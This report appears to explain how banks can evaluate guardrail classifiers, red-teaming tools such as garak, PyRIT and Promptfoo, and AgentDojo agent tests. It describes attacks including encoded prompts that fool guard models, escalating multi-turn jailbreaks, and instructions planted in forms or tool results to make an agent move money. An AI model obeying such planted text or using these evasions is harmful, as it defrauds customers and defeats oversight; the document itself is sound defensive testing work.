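In 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, published *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. It partnered with NVIDIA on the comparison, which included NVIDIA's own guard models, but states that it carried out the analysis independently. Each model classified the same 7,232 prompts: 1,699 from the WildGuardTest dataset, 5,083 from ToxicChat and 450 from XSTest.

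The headline score is the unweighted average of a model's F1 on the three datasets, so one XSTest prompt counts about eleven times as much as one ToxicChat prompt. The comparison covers only prompts, so it doesn't measure how well a guard model judges replies. Some models needed a written policy, which Artificial Analysis supplied, so their scores partly depend on how well that policy matched the datasets' labels. Artificial Analysis concluded that there is no single best guardrail. Some models catch more harmful prompts but also block more harmless ones, so a company has to choose based on which error is worse for it.

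An average over datasets can also combine very different results. Liu and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard on several datasets of prompts. The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. Qwen3Guard labels some messages "controversial", which count as unsafe in the "strict" results and safe in the "loose" results.

| Dataset | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard, strict | Qwen3Guard, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
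| ToxicChat | 54.0 | 68.5 | 82.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 79.1 | 68.4 | 81.2 |
| Aegis | 71.9 | 91.6 | 76.2 |
| WildGuardTest | 76.6 | 89.7 | 86.6 |
| HarmBench | 98.9 | 100.0 | 98.5 |

Llama Guard 3 scores 45 points higher on HarmBench than on ToxicChat, partly because the datasets define harm differently. When a customer pastes in a scammer's message to ask about it, people who label by the words will mark it toxic, while those who label by the customer's purpose will mark it safe. The same verdict is therefore right on one dataset and wrong on the other.

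Qwen3Guard's results isolate this effect, because the model's output is identical in the strict and loose columns. Treating "controversial" messages as safe raises its score on ToxicChat by 14 points and lowers its score on Aegis by 15. Aegis's labelers evidently counted many borderline messages as harmful, while ToxicChat's did not. In *GuardSet-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute such differences to the benchmarks, which often use "ad hoc risk taxonomies" instead of categories from established safety policies.

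F1 scores also depend on the share of harmful prompts in the test set. About 7% of ToxicChat prompts are toxic, while all HarmBench prompts are harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100 on HarmBench. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would have an F1 of about 70 if 7% of the prompts were harmful, 92 if half were, and 95 if all were. The bank therefore can't tell from a HarmBench score near 100 how many honest customers the detector would block.

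### Prompts, reasoning and replies

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can be harmful even if the answer isn't. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) describes a model that was asked about hiding mace from airport security. The model worked through ways to do so in its reasoning and then refused in its reply. A check on the reply alone would miss the harmful reasoning, which matters if the application displays or stores it.

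Wu and colleagues tested 18 guard models on nearly 2,000 English and Chinese prompts and on 5,000 sets of reasoning and replies that four models wrote in response. The average F1 was 75.8 for prompts, 70.5 for replies and 66.3 for reasoning. Fourteen of the 18 guard models scored highest on prompts and lowest on reasoning. Reasoning was probably hardest because most guard models were trained on prompts and replies.

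Scores varied widely around the averages. On reasoning, the first Llama Guard scored 24.3, while the best model, Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, scored 84.3. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 mostly erred by flagging harmless text, while Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard mostly erred by missing harmful text. PolyGuard, the most accurate on prompts, missed 9.6% of the harmful prompts and flagged 9.1% of the harmless ones. At that rate, the bank's guardrail would stop about 91,000 harmless requests a day, although ordinary banking questions should be easier to judge than the prompts in this test.

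Simple encodings defeated most of the guard models. The benchmark included prompts in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and in a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. PolyGuard's F1 was 91.2 across all prompts but 4.6 on encoded prompts. These attacks came from a fixed list, and attackers who adapt their methods can do more.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the explanations that some guard models give for their verdicts cite the right evidence. They compared the words in each explanation with the passages that the annotators had picked out. The best model's overlap score was 14.9 out of 100. Paraphrasing the evidence lowers this score, but some explanations left the evidence out completely. Staff who review blocked messages at the bank should therefore read the message itself and not rely on the explanation.

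Three large language models chose most of the correct answers in this benchmark by majority vote. People labeled only the items for which the models could not quote valid evidence. The scores therefore measure agreement with those models more than agreement with human reviewers.

### Harmless requests that get blocked

False positives are most common for harmless messages that resemble attacks. Shire and Kim assembled 1,472 such messages. They selected 872 that mention topics such as security or system prompts from public collections of prompts and conversations, and wrote the other 600. Their best detector flagged 1.2% of the harmless items in the ordinary test data, 31% of the public messages and 48% of the ones they wrote.

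The researchers chose difficult messages, so these figures don't estimate performance on ordinary traffic. But a bank's customers do write such messages. A customer might report that a caller told them to disregard the bank's security instructions, or ask why that phrase is dangerous. One of the simpler detectors assigned a 72% probability of being an attack to a similar question, which asked why a phrase is risky in a legal research tool.

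Downloadable detectors had the same problem to varying degrees. The second column gives the share of attacks each one caught in the ordinary test data.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Difficult harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 37% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 42% | 18% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 86% | 22% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94% | 80% |

The detectors that caught more attacks also blocked more of the difficult harmless prompts. Prompt Guard 2 had a 15% false positive rate here, although Meta had tuned it to 1% on its own data. Such a rate applies only to messages similar to those used to measure it. Llama Guard caught a low share of attacks, as expected, because Meta trained it to find harmful content, not injections.

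Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. In one training run of Shire and Kim's best detector, 32% of the difficult harmless prompts scored above 0.9, as high as real attacks. The researchers tried every threshold for each of the three detectors they had trained, and no threshold gave an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging 10% or fewer of the difficult public prompts.

Shire and Kim then retrained the best detector with 419 additional harmless examples that mention security. The share of their own prompts that it flagged fell from 48% to 0.1%, but the rate for the public prompts stayed at 31%. The new examples resembled their own prompts, and the detector seems to have learned mainly that style. This suggests that the bank could collect real customer messages that the guardrail blocked by mistake and train on those, though Shire and Kim did not test this.

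The format and subject of a text also affect how often detectors raise false alarms. The best detector flagged 81% of difficult harmless prompts when the researchers wrapped them in JSON (a format software uses to exchange data), padded them with other text, or put an official-looking instruction in front. Tool results often arrive in JSON, so the bank could see many more false alarms on them than on chat messages. Two of the other detectors flagged about 1% of harmless financial texts but 25% of harmless legal ones, so they may flag passages from a loan contract far more often than questions about fees.

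Content detectors make similar mistakes. Wu and colleagues describe a case in which gpt-oss-safeguard flagged a harmless question about investment products, of a kind a bank would get every day, as a request for unqualified financial advice. It also flagged the model's reasoning and reply, which were harmless too.

A general content detector may therefore work better for flagging messages for a second check than for blocking them outright. *PGuard* describes a setup in which its detector scores all traffic and sends only flagged content to a separate guard model that reasons about it.

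### Other languages

Many guard models do worse outside English. On the *GuardBench Leaderboard*, the small version of Llama Guard 3 scores 78 on English prompts and between 66 and 69 on prompts in four other languages. Google's ShieldGemma falls from 77 to between 70 and 73. Developers often have far more training data in English than in other languages, and the first Llama Guard was adapted using only English data.

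Wu and colleagues found the opposite for Chinese, with 17 of the 18 guard models they tested scoring higher on Chinese prompts than on English ones. The exception was Llama Guard 4, which scored 69.1 in English and 57.4 in Chinese. The Chinese prompts were a separate sample rather than translations of the English ones, so they may have been easier. Several of the guard models also build on Alibaba's Qwen models, which have had extensive training in Chinese.

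An average across languages would hide a problem like Llama Guard 4's. If a tenth of the bank's customers write in Spanish, the guardrail could fail badly for them while the overall figures barely change. The bank needs separate false positive and recall figures for each language, measured on messages that people wrote in that language. Shire and Kim's study has no figures for languages other than English because all its prompts are in English.

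### Why published scores are hard to compare

Two scores with the same name often come from different tests. Mozilla.ai keeps a public record of guardrail results and explains its rules in *Benchmarks & Model Cards*. It treats two scores as comparable only if they share the same dataset version, method of converting the dataset's labels into "safe" and "unsafe", metric, rule for setting the threshold, and evaluation harness. Its software does not rank scores together unless they meet these conditions.

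ToxicChat illustrates the first condition, since it exists in two versions, 1123 and 0124, which Mozilla.ai keeps separate. Liu and colleagues used 2,853 examples from ToxicChat, while Artificial Analysis used 5,083. Mozilla.ai's page for one of NVIDIA's guard models, *nemotron content safety*, gives an F1 of 0.82 on the OpenAI Moderation dataset but lists the dataset's version as "unspecified".

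Labels can change a result just as much. Liu and colleagues found that the four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model caught 94.6% of harmful prompts in strict mode and 78.3% in loose mode. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, which tested 14 models on 79,331 samples, reports 84.0% recall for a Qwen guard model of the same size, the highest in that study.

The same study treats recall as the critical metric, on the grounds that missing harmful content is worse than a false alarm. That may be true for a single message, but a bank that receives 999 harmless requests for every hostile one has to count false alarms as well as misses.

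Differences in threshold also often make F1 scores hard to compare. Shire and Kim measured an F1 of 0.904 for ProtectAI's detector at its default threshold of 0.5. When they chose the threshold that worked best on their own validation data, F1 rose to 0.929, but the share of difficult harmless prompts that the detector flagged also rose, from 22% to 32%. A vendor that reports its best possible F1 will seem to beat a rival that reports F1 at a fixed threshold, even if the two detectors are equally good.

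A detector may also have been trained on the test data. Mozilla.ai marks such scores in its records, and its documentation gives the example of Deepset's injection detector, whose developers trained it on the Deepset dataset. A less obvious case is Octopus, one of the 18 guard models that Wu and colleagues tested. Its developers trained it on data from S-Eval, the collection that supplied the harmful prompts for *TRACE*. Octopus still scored lower than several models without that advantage, but its score may overstate how well it handles harmful prompts from other sources.

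## Safety testing before release

To find out whether its assistant will pay out a fraudulent refund, a bank has to attack the assistant before customers use it, because a detector's score on public data doesn't measure this. Such testing is called red teaming, and three free tools automate much of it: garak from NVIDIA, PyRIT from Microsoft, and Promptfoo, originally from a startup and now owned by OpenAI.

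### The testing loop

With all three tools, the tester chooses a risk, loads or generates inputs that might trigger it, and sends them to the application. The tool then grades each response and reports the failures by category.

Suppose the bank wants to know whether a customer can get the assistant to reveal someone else's address. The tester starts with a set of requests for it, some blunt and some disguised, which the tool may also translate or encode. The tool sends each request to a test copy of the assistant, and a grader searches the replies for an invented customer's address. The report might show that the assistant gave the address away in 6 of 400 attempts, and that all six used translated requests.

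The tools use different names for the same parts.

| Part of the loop | garak | PyRIT | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and starting inputs | Probe | Objective, seed dataset | Plugin |
| Changes to the inputs | Buff | Converter | Strategy |
| Connection to the application | Generator | Target | Target |
| Grading | Detector | Scorer | Grader |

Reports from garak need careful reading because their results count responses rather than prompts. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, a result of 840/840 means that all 840 responses seemed acceptable. By default, garak collects five responses to each prompt, so 840 responses come from only 168 prompts.

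### How garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo differ

garak is a scanner for known weaknesses. It has more than 190 probes, and unless the tester narrows the selection it runs all the active ones. Many carry tags from lists such as OWASP's, so the bank could run every probe for prompt injection with one command. This makes garak useful for a first scan, when a team doesn't yet know where its application is weak. But a standard probe can't know that this bank's refund limit is $200. To test that, the bank would have to write its own.

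Each garak probe specifies which detectors should grade the model's responses. This suits failures with a recognisable sign, such as a particular string in the reply. Its probes once mainly sent single prompts, but some now adapt to the model's responses. AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools, reports that version 0.15.0 added one probe that attacks over several turns and another that targets an agent's tools.

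PyRIT is a Python framework for security staff who want to script their own attacks, and multi-turn attacks are central to it. Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* describes the basic version, in which the tester states an objective and a second language model, the adversarial model, writes a message to the application. A scorer judges whether the reply meets the objective. If it doesn't, the adversarial model reads the reply and writes another message. This repeats until the attack succeeds or reaches a turn limit. The adversarial model works best without content moderation, which may cause it to refuse to write the attacks.

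Other PyRIT attacks vary this pattern. Crescendo begins with harmless questions and escalates gradually. If the application refuses, Crescendo removes the failed step from the adversarial model's memory and tries a different approach. Another attack explores several lines of conversation at once and drops the weak ones. PyRIT can also send a fixed series of messages, which requires no adversarial model.

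Microsoft says that multi-turn attacks tend to produce harmful output more reliably than single messages, but they need more requests. Testing 50 objectives with ten turns each could take 500 calls each to the application, the adversarial model and a scorer, whereas single messages would take 50 application calls and 50 gradings. The scorer can return a true-or-false verdict, a rating or a category, and testers can write their own scorers.

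Promptfoo is for developers who want to keep their tests next to the application's code. It runs ordinary quality evaluations as well as safety tests. Its *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 plugins in six categories and describes each as a trained model that writes malicious inputs aimed at one weakness. The tester describes the application's purpose, and Promptfoo uses this description to write the attacks and grade the responses. A bank, for example, can also supply its own policies, such as a refund limit.

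Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* distinguishes static strategies, which apply a fixed change to the input, such as encoding it, from dynamic ones, in which an attacking model refines the input after each response. Dynamic strategies succeed more often and cost more. For agents, Promptfoo recommends adding a strategy that branches into different conversations depending on the agent's replies.

All three tools can run multi-turn attacks, and the choice depends mostly on who will use them and how specific the tests need to be. The tools also change quickly. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists garak 0.17.1 as the latest release in early November, but version 0.18.0 has since replaced it. A team should record the tool's version with every result, because a new failure may come from a new probe rather than a change in the application.

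### The bare model and the whole application

The easiest test is to send prompts straight to the language model. This can show whether the model complies with well-known jailbreaks, which helps a team choose between models. But the model alone has no refund function, policy library or customer records, so the test can't show whether a bank's assistant will refund the wrong customer.

A test of the whole application sends each message through the guardrails and the bank's own code, as a customer's message would go. The tester needs a copy of the application with invented customers and a refund system that moves no real money. To test for indirect injection, the tester also has to plant text in places such as the dispute form, because a scan that sends only chat messages won't cover that route.

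The test also has to specify which user is asking. A sample configuration in Promptfoo's documentation has separate fields for the user's identity and the message. The bank could log in as one invented customer and ask for another's records, a test it can't reproduce by sending a prompt to the model alone.

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 120 models with the providers' content filters left on, because that is what users encounter. This is more realistic than testing without the filters, but it still leaves out everything the bank has added.

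Whole-application tests don't show which layer blocked an attack. If the input guardrail blocks every attack, the test doesn't show what the model would do if the guardrail timed out and failed open. NVIDIA's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* addresses this by running garak on a sample chatbot with different protections. A copy of the guide, Mintlify's *Vulnerability scanning*, lists four setups: the bare model, the model with general instructions, the model with those instructions and dialog rails, and the model with all of these plus input and output checks. The published scores come from an old model, but the design is useful. If 30 of 1,000 attacks succeed with the guardrail off and 2 with it on, the bank knows how much it depends on that layer.

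### AgentDojo's two scores

AgentDojo, the test environment that Meta used for LlamaFirewall, simulates four settings where an agent works: an office with email and calendars, a bank, a travel service and a team chat. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, each of which combines a user's task with an attacker's goal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 such combinations.

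AgentDojo inserts an attack at marked places in the environment where an outsider could realistically put text, such as an email body or a file, and gives the agent the user's task. When the agent finishes, code inspects the state of the environment, including whether an email was sent or money moved. Separate checks determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Because no LLM judge is involved, a polite or confusing reply can't affect the verdict.

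In the dispute-form case, the assistant would pass a test that scored only the summary, even if it had also changed the email address.

A test that scored only whether attacks succeed would have the opposite fault, because an agent that does nothing would get a perfect score. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares several defences on AgentDojo, using agents built on GPT-4.1. The paper's own defence uses a language model to find planted instructions in tool results and remove them before the agent reads the text. The table shows some of the results.

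| Defence | User's task completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 54.5% |
| Repeating the user's request | 76.4% | 29.9% |
| Injection classifier (DeBERTa) | 29.7% | 18.9% |
| Limiting the agent's tools | 18.8% | 0.8% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 72.0% | 0.0% |

Limiting the agent's tools stopped attacks nearly as well as PromptArmor, but the agent then completed fewer than one in five of the users' tasks, probably because the restriction often removed a tool it needed. Repeating the user's request had the best score for useful work, but almost 30% of attacks still succeeded.

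The first column is the percentage of runs in which the agent completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, averaged over four kinds of attack. The second is the percentage of attacker goals achieved by at least one of the four attacks. The two figures for an unprotected agent add up to more than 100% because only the first is an average over the attacks.

AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request, with no injection. If the agent can't do the task even then, a failed attack is weak evidence that its defences work. The same attack might succeed against a more capable model that can do the task.

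Inspecting the final state has limits too. An attack succeeds in this comparison only if the agent completes every step, so an attack that got the agent to copy a customer's file but not send it would count as a failure. A test for leaks also has to inspect the agent's replies, because telling a stranger a customer's address changes nothing in the database.

### What repeated attempts reveal

An attacker can usually try more than once, and the chance of a success builds up just as the chance of a false alarm does over several checks. If each independent try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

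1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With a 1% chance per try, 100 tries give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A 1% attack success rate may be acceptable for attacks that elicit rude replies but not for attacks that obtain refunds, because a fraudster can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

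A clean test doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean result:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean tries, the bank can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. At a 1% rate, an attacker with 100 tries would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that this chance is at most 5%, the bank would need about 5,800 clean tries.

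A failure rate based on only a few failures is also imprecise. If 3 of 300 attacks succeed, the measured rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. AppSec Santa reports that garak has calculated such intervals since version 0.14.1 using the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the results and measures how much the rate varies. A simple bootstrap gives no useful interval when no attacks succeed, because every sample contains only zeros. In that case, the bank should use 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of attacks, as the approximate 95% upper limit on the rate.

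These formulas fail when the tries aren't independent, and in safety tests they often aren't. Five responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. With *m* responses per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the effective number of tries is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If a test of 840 responses, five per prompt, finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate depends on how correlated the responses to each prompt are. With no correlation, they count as 840 independent tries, and the limit is about 0.4%. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as 280, and the limit is 1.1%. If all five responses always agree, they count as only 168, and the limit is 1.8%. Developers can also set a model to choose its most likely token every time, as *PromptArmor* did, and repeating a prompt then adds almost no information. *PromptArmor*'s 0.0% result calls for the same caution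 because its 629 cases reuse the same 97 user tasks, so the limit of about 0.5% that the formula would give is too low.

Dependence between attempts also changes what an attacker can achieve. Suppose that, out of 100 attacks, one always works on the assistant and the others never do. The average success rate is 1%, and an attacker who picks one attack at random and repeats it 100 times still has a 1% chance of succeeding. An attacker who tries all 100 will find the one that works and can then use it every time. An attacker who learns from each refusal can also do much better than the formula predicts.

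In a multi-turn test, each conversation counts as one attempt because each turn depends on the ones before it. Ten conversations of ten turns each are therefore ten attempts, not 100.

### Fixed attack lists

Running the same fixed list of attacks on two versions of an application is a good way to compare them, because a change in the failure rate can't come from a change in the attacks. Any attack that succeeds also exposes a real weakness. The *Red teaming* guide for Strands Agents, an open-source kit for building agents, recommends keeping every successful attack and rerunning it after each change.

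Strands Agents calls a pass "evidence, not a guarantee". The list can't show how the application will handle attacks that aren't on it. The 3/*n* limit applies only to further attacks drawn from the same source, and future attackers won't limit themselves to that source. Developers also train on public lists, so a rising pass rate may mean only that the application has learned the list.

Comparisons between lists are even weaker. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that attack success rates often don't support conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger. Sometimes the rates measure different things, and sometimes they are poor measures of what they are meant to capture. For example, one team might report the share of single tries that succeed, while another counts an attack as successful if any of ten tries works.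 If each try independently has a 5% chance of success, the first team reports 5% and the second 40% for the same application.

### How wrong grades distort the result

An attack success rate depends on the grader as well as the application. Let *A* be the true rate, *S* the share of successful attacks that the grader recognises, and *F* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes. The reported rate is

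*AS* + (1 − *A*)*F*

Suppose 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the grader detects 90% of successful attacks (*S*) but wrongly counts 3% of failed ones as successes (*F*). It finds 9 of the 10 successes and adds about 30 false ones, so the reported success rate is 3.9%, nearly four times the true rate of 1%. If a change to the application doubles the true rate to 2%, the reported rate rises only to 4.7%, which makes a serious decline in safety look small. A grader that has no false positives but misses half the successes would instead report half the true rate.

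If the bank knows *S* and *F*, it can recover the true rate as (reported rate − *F*) / (*S* − *F*). Here that is (0.0387 − 0.03) / 0.87, or 1%. To estimate *S* and *F*, staff have to grade a sample of responses by hand, including responses that the grader marked as safe. When successes are rare, a small error in *F* can change the result substantially. If *F* were actually 3.5%, the true rate would be only 0.4% for the same reported rate.

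One of Microsoft's demonstrations of PyRIT shows that a grade can be debatable. The objective was to get step-by-step instructions for picking a lock. After two turns, the scorer recorded a success with the highest possible score, although the model's replies were largely a survey of old and modern techniques, with few steps a reader could follow. In another demonstration on the same page, the model under attack also grades the result. It graded correctly in that case, but using the same model for both roles risks repeating its mistakes in the grading.

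Text graders can also mistake a claimed action for a real one. Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* advises testers to give the grader a few marked examples, one of which counts a reply announcing a flight booking as an unauthorised action. For the bank, a reply such as "I've refunded your $900" could mean that the money has gone or that the assistant falsely claimed to have sent it. These failures need different remedies, and testers can tell which one occurred only by checking the refund system's records.

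Deniz and colleagues found that automated judges are more reliable on some datasets than others, and sometimes misjudge borderline cases or decline to answer. They combined several judges with fixed rules, then scored everything again with two general-purpose judges, which agreed almost perfectly on the overall scores. This agreement is some evidence that the scores are right, but two models with similar training can make the same mistake.

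The grader may also change between runs. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, so any team that uses it as a judge will have to choose another model. Unless the new judge first grades a stored set of old responses, the team can't tell whether a shift in the attack success rate comes from the application or the judge.

Attempts that end in an error need their own category. If the test system times out on 200 of 1,000 attacks and the report counts those as safe, the pass rate rises even though those tests never finished. In the worst case, the tests don't run at all. Gonzales (2026) warns in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* that such a failure can be harder to spot than a bad answer, especially if the release process still approves the release.

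### OpenAI and Promptfoo

On March 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement to acquire Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that run AI agents. The companies did not disclose the price. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*, Promptfoo had raised more than $23 million and was reportedly valued at $86 million after its funding round in July 2025.

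OpenAI said it would keep building the open-source Promptfoo project. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo promised to maintain it as a tool for any AI model or application and to support a range of providers. They reported that more than 350,000 developers had used it and that 130,000 used it each month.

According to the March announcements, the deal was subject to customary closing conditions. It now appears to be complete. A notice dated March 16 in a copy of Promptfoo's project page says the company "has joined OpenAI", and the main project page later described it as part of OpenAI. The software still has the MIT licence, which lets anyone inspect, change and redistribute the code.

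In June, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Evals, its hosted evaluation product, on November 30 and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement. OpenAI (2026) warns customers who recreate their tests in Promptfoo to validate any LLM judge before relying on it. In *Red teaming*, OpenAI also offers large companies a managed testing service and directs others to the open-source tool.

OpenAI's acquisition of Promptfoo creates a conflict of interest, because companies use the tool to compare OpenAI's models with those of its competitors. *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, by the private-company research firm Sacra, argues that the main risk is to buyers' trust, since the software still works with many providers. *OpenAI buys Promptfoo*, from the newsletter of the software vendor TinyFish, points out that the default grader ran on GPT-5 and that OpenAI had announced no formal separation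 between the open-source project and its commercial platform. It also argues that copying the code is much easier than rebuilding the community that maintains it.

None of this shows that Promptfoo favours OpenAI's models. The open licence makes a crude bias in the code fairly easy to find, but reading the code wouldn't reveal a subtle bias, which could come from the models that write the attacks and grade the responses. Switching to garak or PyRIT wouldn't remove the problem, because NVIDIA develops both garak and guardrails that a customer might test with it, and Microsoft maintains PyRIT and sells access to models.

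A bank that uses Promptfoo to choose between an OpenAI model and a rival can reduce the risk of bias by choosing the attacks in advance, sending the same ones to both models, and having judges from two different developers grade the responses. Staff should then read the cases on which the judges disagree and a random sample of the rest. For refunds and changes of address, the bank can skip the judges and check its test database, as AgentDojo does.

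## General evaluation frameworks compared with safety tools

An assistant that resists every attack may still tell the bank's customers the wrong fee. An evaluation harness measures how often this happens by running the assistant on ordinary questions and grading the replies. Safety testing tools work in much the same way, and Zhao and colleagues count Promptfoo among the 57 harnesses in their study. The two kinds of tool differ mainly in their inputs and in what counts as a bad result.

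### One test case, from set-up to report

Suppose the bank tests its assistant on the question "Do I have to pay for a new card?" The correct answer is that the first replacement each year is free. Zhao and colleagues divide a harness's work into five stages: provisioning, specification, execution, assessment and reporting.

During provisioning, or set-up, the bank's developers install the harness and enter the keys it needs to call the assistant. Only 12 of the 57 harnesses come as a container, a package that includes all the other software the harness depends on. With the rest, two developers can end up with slightly different installations.

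In the specification stage, the developers connect the assistant, the test questions and the grading standard. The standard can be a reference answer, which 91.2% of the harnesses support, or an LLM judge with written criteria, which 61.4% support. Only 28.1% can connect to an agent that takes several steps, so most couldn't test whether the assistant issues a refund correctly.

During execution, the harness sends the assistant the card question and several hundred others, and stores the replies. Almost all the harnesses can process prepared questions in batches like this. About a third can also run a loop in which an agent acts, receives a result and acts again.

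Assessment involves scoring each reply and then combining the scores. If 328 of 400 replies are correct, the assistant scores 82%. Nearly every harness calculates such averages, but only 22.8% quantify the uncertainty around them. Suppose a new version of the assistant scores 84%. If the two runs were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points, so the 2-point gain could easily be luck. The bank can get a tighter estimate by giving both versions the same questions and comparing their replies question by question.

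Reporting turns the scores into charts, tables or a dashboard. Only five harnesses (8.8%) can automatically alert a team when a score drops below earlier results. With the others, someone at the bank has to remember to compare new scores with earlier ones.

### Where harnesses fail

To find out what goes wrong in practice, Zhao and colleagues collected 19,638 issues (bug reports, feature requests and questions) from the harnesses' GitHub pages. They labelled a random sample of 377 by hand, then refined a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 until it closely matched their labels. They used it to identify 16,560 issues that affected the running of evaluations and to sort them by stage and cause.

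The specification stage accounted for 41.4% of these issues. Nearly half of the problems with connecting a model involved a remote service, such as a failed login or a changed address. About three quarters of the problems with test inputs involved stored datasets that had become unavailable, changed format or failed during preparation.

The most common causes were missing features (24.3%), poor documentation (20.3%) and missing checks on inputs or results (17.2%). Faulty calculations caused only 8.3%, but they can be the hardest to notice because the harness still returns a plausible number. In one case, the same model scored 0.615 on a set of trivia questions when run with one program and 0.070 with another. In a second case, a test for social bias misclassified more than 8,000 answers because its code assumed the possible answers always came in a certain order.

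These shares measure how often people reported each fault, not how much damage it did. The 8.3% for faulty calculations is probably an underestimate, because users whose installation fails never reach the scoring, and nobody reports a wrong score they haven't noticed. The study also covers only popular open-source harnesses. The bank can check for silent errors by having the harness grade a few replies whose correct scores it already knows. If a copy of the reference answer doesn't get full marks, something is wrong with the harness.

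### Frameworks for models, agents and applications

The LM Evaluation Harness, from the research group EleutherAI, runs language models on published tests and is under active development. A May 2026 release added support for more ways of running models, along with new tests that include very long documents and Japanese financial questions (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026, *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*). The release also fixed several silent errors. One reading test had been leaving out the question, and a function meant to return the median score had returned an arbitrary one.

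HELM, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), is also mainly for testing models. It provides standard datasets and measures qualities such as efficiency and bias as well as accuracy. According to CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the framework entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* says new versions will appear only as needed and suggests other frameworks for users who need active support. HELM remains useful for checking older results, but it would be a poor choice for a new project.

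Results from either framework, like those from safety tests of the model alone, can help the bank choose a model, but they don't cover the bank's own documents or code.

Inspect is better suited to agents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, develops it with Meridian Labs. The institute's *Inspect* lists more than 200 ready-made evaluations, plus datasets, agents, tools and scorers that developers can combine into their own. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* notes that Inspect can also run agents built with other software. The bank could therefore use it to test its assistant with a simulated refund function.

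An agent under test may run commands or visit websites, and Inspect can confine it to a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. The UK AI Security Institute describes three kinds of restriction, which limit the tools the agent may use, its access to the host computer and its access to the network. A developer can therefore let an agent run code while blocking its internet access.

DeepEval and Ragas evaluate complete applications. DeepEval can generate test questions, record the steps an application takes and break results down by group. Ragas is best known for testing applications that search documents, and its judges can check whether the retrieved passages support a reply without a reference answer. The study by Zhao and colleagues included both tools and required signs of activity within the previous 12 months.

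### Exact matches, reference texts and judges

The simplest way to grade a reply is exact matching, which compares the reply with the reference character by character, sometimes after removing differences in capitals or spacing. This works for multiple-choice letters and account balances in a fixed format, but fails for ordinary prose because "$40" and "forty dollars" don't match.

Reference-based metrics give a reply partial credit for similarity to a reference text. ROUGE-L, for instance, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. It divides that sequence's length by the reference's length to get recall, and by the reply's length to get precision, then usually combines the two into F1.

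The false reply "The first replacement card each year is not free" contains all eight words of the reference "The first replacement card each year is free" in order, so its recall is 8/8, its precision is 8/9 and its F1 is 0.94. The correct reply "You can replace your card once a year at no cost" shares only "card" and "year" with the reference, so its F1 is 0.21, less than a quarter of the false reply's score.

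Other metrics convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measure how close the two lists are. They detect more paraphrases, but can still rate a sentence and its negation as similar.

An LLM judge can work with or without a reference answer. It can match "at no cost" with "free", and the bank can change the criteria by editing the text. But the bank has to measure how often the judge is wrong.

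### Known biases in judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges and collected about 541,000 judgments. Each judge chose the better of two answers, and the researchers showed every pair in both orders to measure position bias. An unbiased judge would choose each position half the time, and the score is how far a judge's rate is from 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192, which means it favoured one position about 69% of the time.

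Qwen was also very consistent, with a reliability of 0.992 on repeated runs, because it made the same mistakes every time. Repeating a test therefore exposes an erratic judge like the one Mozilla.ai examined, but not a consistently biased one like Qwen. The bank can find this bias by running every comparison in both orders and counting a win only if the same answer wins twice.

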